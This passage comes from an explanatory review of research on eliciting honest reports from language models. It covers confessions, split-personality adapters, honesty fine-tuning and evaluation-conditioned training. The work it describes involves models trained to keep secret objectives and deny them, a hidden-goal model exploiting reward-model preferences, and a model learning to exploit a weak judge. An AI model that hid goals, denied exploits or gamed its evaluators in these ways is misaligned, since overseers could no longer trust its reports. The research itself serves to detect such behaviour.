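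The training contained no facts about the tests, so it can't have taught the models the missing answers. Three of the five models had been trained to lie, and any further training might have made them forget that. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text, which helped much less.

Training on a smaller data set can also make a model much more likely to admit that it has a secret objective. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with secret instructions, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline, and told it to keep them confidential. The original model never admitted to having a secret objective. After training, the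 model reported whether it had one almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, and under further questioning it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It still carried out the secret instructions as often as before.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested models that nobody had altered for an experiment. Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the facts. Fine-tuning the models to be honest about unrelated matters was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers to 90 test questions, but no technique removed all the false answers.

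Another successful technique had the model continue a document rather than answer as an assistant. The researchers wrote an opening in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges a question, and let the model continue from the words "Unbiased AI:". The model predicted what this imagined writer would say, and the prediction was accurate because unbiased writers know these facts. The technique would be less useful for a fact that no writer knows.

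### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a scheme based on rewards instead of examples. After the model answers a user, developers ask it for a second output, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

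In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right, then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model that reasons before answering, and tested it on tasks unlike its training that were meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so if the model had misbehaved in 20% of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. The company also trained a control model without confessions, and reports that the scheme made misbehaviour significantly more visible.

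The scheme needs no labels showing whether an answer really complied. According to OpenAI, it works because an accurate account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one that satisfies the judge. Christiano and colleagues had left open whether this would hold for a reporter in the SmartVault.

An experiment in which the same easily fooled model judged both the answers and the confessions gives some support to the company's view. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge, so its answers got worse by the standards of a stronger evaluator. Its confessions became more accurate, however, and by the end of training they disclosed nearly every failure to comply. Admitting the exploit was an easier way to earn the reward than trying to fool the judge in the confessions too.

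However, an admission of cheating is easy for a judge to believe. An honest confession would lose reward if the judge marked a true report as false, such as a count that includes a chair nobody else has noticed. The weak-judge experiment does not appear to have tested this harder case. Confessions also depend on the model recognising its own mistakes, and nearly all the missed confessions involved ambiguous instructions or errors that the model had not noticed.

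### An honest persona that developers can switch on

Training a model to report honestly on its answers can also change the answers users see. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, avoid this by putting the training into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that stays off while the model answers. Developers then turn the adapter on and add a prompt that tells the model, for example, that its personality has changed and that it should review its answer honestly. The model writes a review that ends with "pass" or "fail".

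Dietz and colleagues gave the reviewer that wrote the training reviews more information than the answers alone. Without it, the adapter might simply learn to predict what another reviewer would write from those answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. The model being trained answered under both sets. Claude then compared the answers, knowing which instructions had produced each, and wrote the review that the adapter should learn to produce. This gave 28,321 examples from several models, covering 11 kinds of fault.

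The main test used a Llama version of the hidden-goal model. Its developers had taught it about invented preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit them and deny doing so. Half the answers in the test exploited one of these preferences:

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden-goal model itself | 0% | 100% | 50% |
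| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The hidden-goal model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The researchers trained each version once and reported the best result from two to four review prompts. No training example contained the invented preferences. A version trained without examples about flattery, exploiting rewards or similar faults also averaged 96.0%. The reviews often named the exact preference behind an answer, which an outside reader couldn't have known.

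The adapter must therefore use information inside the model, but it need not recover how the model produced a particular answer. The model had learned the list of invented preferences, so it could recognise one by rereading the answer. The best version does process the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changes the activations. Versions that kept the original activations averaged only 85% to 87%.

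Dietz and colleagues roughly estimated how much the reviews rely on surface clues by swapping the neutral and biased instructions so that they no longer matched the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points when a Gemma model reviewed Gemma's answers. It fell by 4.5 points when they trained and tested a Gemma model on Qwen's answers, where it had no reasoning of its own to draw on. They attribute the 4.5-point drop to surface clues and the remaining 4.7 points of the larger drop to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning.

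The adapter also did very badly at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, and so have nothing to report.

### Naming a better evaluator than any in training

All these schemes try to reward or demonstrate honesty directly. Evaluation-conditioned training, the proposal to train a model under evaluators of varying quality, instead uses feedback known to be flawed. Each training example describes the evaluator that gave the feedback, and at deployment developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training.

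*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this on one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer to a sum, and a Qwen model with seven billion parameters says whether it is correct. The reward depends on how suggestible the evaluator is, written *s*:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | The larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| The user is wrong | *s* | 1 |

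During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the prompt stated its value. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero. The researchers ran the experiment nine times, along with two comparisons, one without descriptions and one with descriptions that they had shuffled at random:

| Training | Wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
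| No descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine runs with two different outcomes. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to adjust its answers to the evaluator. In the other three, it still tended to agree, as it had before training.

The reward table helps to explain the result. When the user is wrong, agreement earns *s* and disagreement earns 1, so the honest answer earns a higher reward whenever *s* is below 1. If *s* was spread evenly around 1, that was half of the training examples. A model with correct descriptions could learn to be honest with less suggestible evaluators, then extrapolate to evaluators who were even less suggestible. Without descriptions, agreement and disagreement earned the same on average, so training did not push the model toward either. A harder version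 would use only values of *s* above 1, so that no evaluator in training rewarded correcting a user more than agreeing.

The second experiment is closer to this harder version. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on political articles that all had a slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and described the slant in each prompt. They then prompted the model for "UNBIASED" writing. Another language model compared its responses to paired requests from opposite political sides and rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed. The figure was 49.8% after training without the slant descriptions and 49.4% after training with shuffled ones.

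The original Llama model, without fine-tuning, scored 82.0% when given the same request for unbiased writing, although it refused more often. Training on slanted articles therefore lowered the score, and correct descriptions recovered nearly half of the loss. The descriptions are still useful when developers have no better data, which is the situation the researchers had in mind. They treat the figures as a rough guide, partly because the model that judged the responses is closely related to the one that wrote the training articles.

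In both experiments, the model needed only an ability it already had, either adding small numbers or writing without a slant. To imagine a perfect judge of a question that no person can answer, it would have to know the answer and also know that "perfect" means correct, not just well informed.

### Scores that depend on known answers

The experiments withheld answers from the training schemes, but the researchers still needed answers to score the results:

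| Scheme | Where the answers for scoring came from |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labels from a search | Benchmark answers, people's votes and what bloggers said about themselves |
| Honesty fine-tuning | The models' behaviour in other settings, and what researchers had trained them to hide |
| Confessions | A stronger evaluator, in the experiment with the weak judge |
| Split personality training | A list of the invented preferences |
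| Evaluation-conditioned training | Arithmetic, and a language model's judgement of even-handedness |

High scores therefore show that honest reporting can carry over to questions whose labels the training did not use. A person with the right information could have answered nearly every question, so a system that predicted such a person's answers would have scored just as well. Even on the blog posts, where ordinary readers did poorly, the bloggers knew the answer.

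The researchers also used the known answers to choose among techniques. Casademunt and colleagues tuned each technique on ten questions before the main test, and Dietz and colleagues reported their best prompts. Developers couldn't do this for questions whose answers people can't check. They would have to choose a scheme by its results on questions people can answer and assume that the ranking held for the others. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing until it caused serious harm.

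The model's confidence might not reveal the failure either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions with no factual answer, and measured how much of the spread in a method's scores came from the maths. A method that was equally confident about both would get 50%, and one that treated the opinions as unanswerable would get much more. Every method without labels for these questions got below 60%, including some that were good at the maths.
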